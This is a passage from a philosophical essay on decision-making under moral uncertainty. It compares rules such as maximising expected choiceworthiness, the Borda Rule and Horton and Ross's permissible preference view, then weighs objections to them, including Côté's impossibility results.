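| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Credences and values comparable across theories | Split | Anne |
| My Favourite Theory | The most credible theory's verdict | Anne | Anne |
| My Favourite Option | Credences and each theory's verdict | Anne | Anne |
| Borda Rule | Credences and each theory's ranking | Anne | Anne |
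| Equal range | Credences and differences in value within each theory | Split | Anne |
| Equal variance, over these three options | The same, and a weight for each option | Split | Anne |
| Dividing resources | Credences and something to divide | Split, 60 to 40 | Split, 60 to 40 |
| Externalism | The true theory and credences about facts | Anne or Charlotte, whichever is truly best | Anne or Charlotte, whichever is truly best |
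| Permissible preference view | Credences and a set of permissible preferences | Split | Anne or Charlotte |

The last row assumes weights from 0.3 to 0.7. A stricter standard might require Susan's preferences to respect the theories' agreement about the value of Anne's welfare. Only a weight of 0.5 would then be permissible, and the view would give the same results as maximising expected choiceworthiness in both versions. The two rules differ only if people may care more or less about a theory's concerns than such comparisons suggest, or if no comparison is available.

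Susan might be unsure which rule to follow. A result by Philip Trammell, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could help her. Under moderately strong assumptions, if she applies her candidate rules to her uncertainty about the rules themselves, then to her uncertainty at the next level, and so on, their rankings of her options eventually converge. But the result applies to rules that rank options, and Horton and Ross's rule only sorts them into permissible and impermissible. Someone who gives their rule some credence would have to add a ranking to it before using this method.

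### Does the view permit too much?

When splitting works poorly, Susan wants to know which patient to treat, and the permissible preference view lets her treat either. Under most rival rules, she should treat Anne. The permissible preference view gives even less guidance if the theories only rank her options. Some utility functions that fit both rankings put splitting close to the top on both theories, and others put it close to the bottom. Unless the standard excludes some of these functions, all three options are permissible.

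Seventeenth-century Catholic theologians had a similar dispute. The Jansenists held that a person should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more permissive. They held, for instance, that a person may do an act if the principle permitting it is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Under that rule, Susan may not treat Charlotte if she thinks there is a 0.6 probability that treating Anne is obligatory. The permissible preference view allows her to treat Charlotte, so it is more permissive than the Jesuit rule in this case.

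Defenders can reply that a rule for permissibility doesn't have to select a single option. The law permits a driver to take any of several roads, and nobody thinks it defective for not recommending one. A person can choose among permissible options by following her own preferences or tossing a coin. And if Dorr and colleagues are right that there is almost always one thing a person *ought* to do, a separate theory can specify it.

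MacAskill and colleagues come close to accepting this division of labour. They use "appropriate" for what a rational and morally conscientious person would prefer, which may differ from what is permissible. They recognise a problem like the bystander's. If a theory ranks a sacrifice above refusing, a person has to make the sacrifice even when she is certain that it is optional. They therefore suggest that a person who believes such a theory may want separate accounts of permissibility and appropriateness. She could use Horton and Ross's rule to find her permissible options, then compare them by expected choiceworthiness.

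The reply answers the demand for a single recommendation, but a rule for permissibility can still be too lax. When splitting works poorly, Susan is like the trustee choosing between the wetland and the clinic, in that her credences matter less as the range of permissible weights widens. If every weight between 0 and 1 is permissible, she may treat Charlotte even if she is 99 per cent sure that chimpanzees don't matter, which would be too little guidance. The complaint is therefore strongest against versions of the view that put few limits on preferences. It is weak against a version with a narrow range, although its proponents then have to defend the limits of that range. A critic can also fairly object that such a version needs two numbers where maximising expected choiceworthiness needs only one.

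The rivals' single answers are also less helpful than they look. When the exchange rate between two theories is clear, a strict standard for preferences gives the same answer as expected choiceworthiness. When it isn't clear, MacAskill and Ord themselves say that expected choiceworthiness is undefined. Makins and Carr try to calculate expected values without comparing theories directly, but their results depend on the strength of a person's desires or on her reasons for using one unit. The Borda Rule and the normalisation rules need no exchange rate. But the Borda Rule can change its answer because of a careless way of splitting the drug that nobody would choose, so a definite answer from it isn't worth much.

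However, the freedom the view allows has a drawback when many people make the same kind of choice. Two doctors with the same credences could treat similar patients differently, and both would act permissibly. A hospital that wants to treat like cases alike will need a policy. It can use Horton and Ross's rule to identify the permissible policies, but it will have to choose among them on other grounds.

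### Côté's impossibility results

In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) raises a more radical objection that applies to most of these rules. He proves impossibility results from ways of defining a moral theory that he describes as reasonable and extremely minimal. He argues that, on these definitions, expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined and any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

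The permissible preference view shares the starting point of these results, since it uses a person's credences in moral theories to reach a verdict. It also takes an expectation across theories, once for each permissible utility function. However, it doesn't assume that there is one correct quantity, choiceworthiness, whose expectation everyone should maximise. So Côté's first conclusion isn't directly about Horton and Ross's rule, but the more general one is.

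Susan's expected value is simple to calculate because there are only two theories and each assigns a number to every option. An expected value can be undefined only if some theories don't assign numbers, or if the collection of theories is too large or too badly behaved for a sum to make sense.

Horton and Ross's rule handles missing numbers better, because a permissible utility function can supply numbers that a theory lacks. It has no such advantage when the problem comes from the collection of theories. Suppose a person gives a credence of 1/2 to one theory, 1/4 to the next, 1/8 to the one after that and so on, and that an act's values on these theories are +2, −4, +8 and so on. The theories then contribute +1, −1, +1 and so on to the expected value, so the sum never converges. Bounded utilities would solve this problem, but they would not help if a person couldn't have well-defined credences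 over all possible moral theories.

A person could respond by considering only the few theories she finds plausible, as Susan does. Each calculation then has an answer, but the answer may change when she learns of another theory, and she needs a reason for leaving the other theories out. Neither Horton and Ross's rule nor maximising expected choiceworthiness provides one, so Côté's general result gives no reason to prefer either rule to the other. The result helps externalists most, because their position requires no credences in moral theories.
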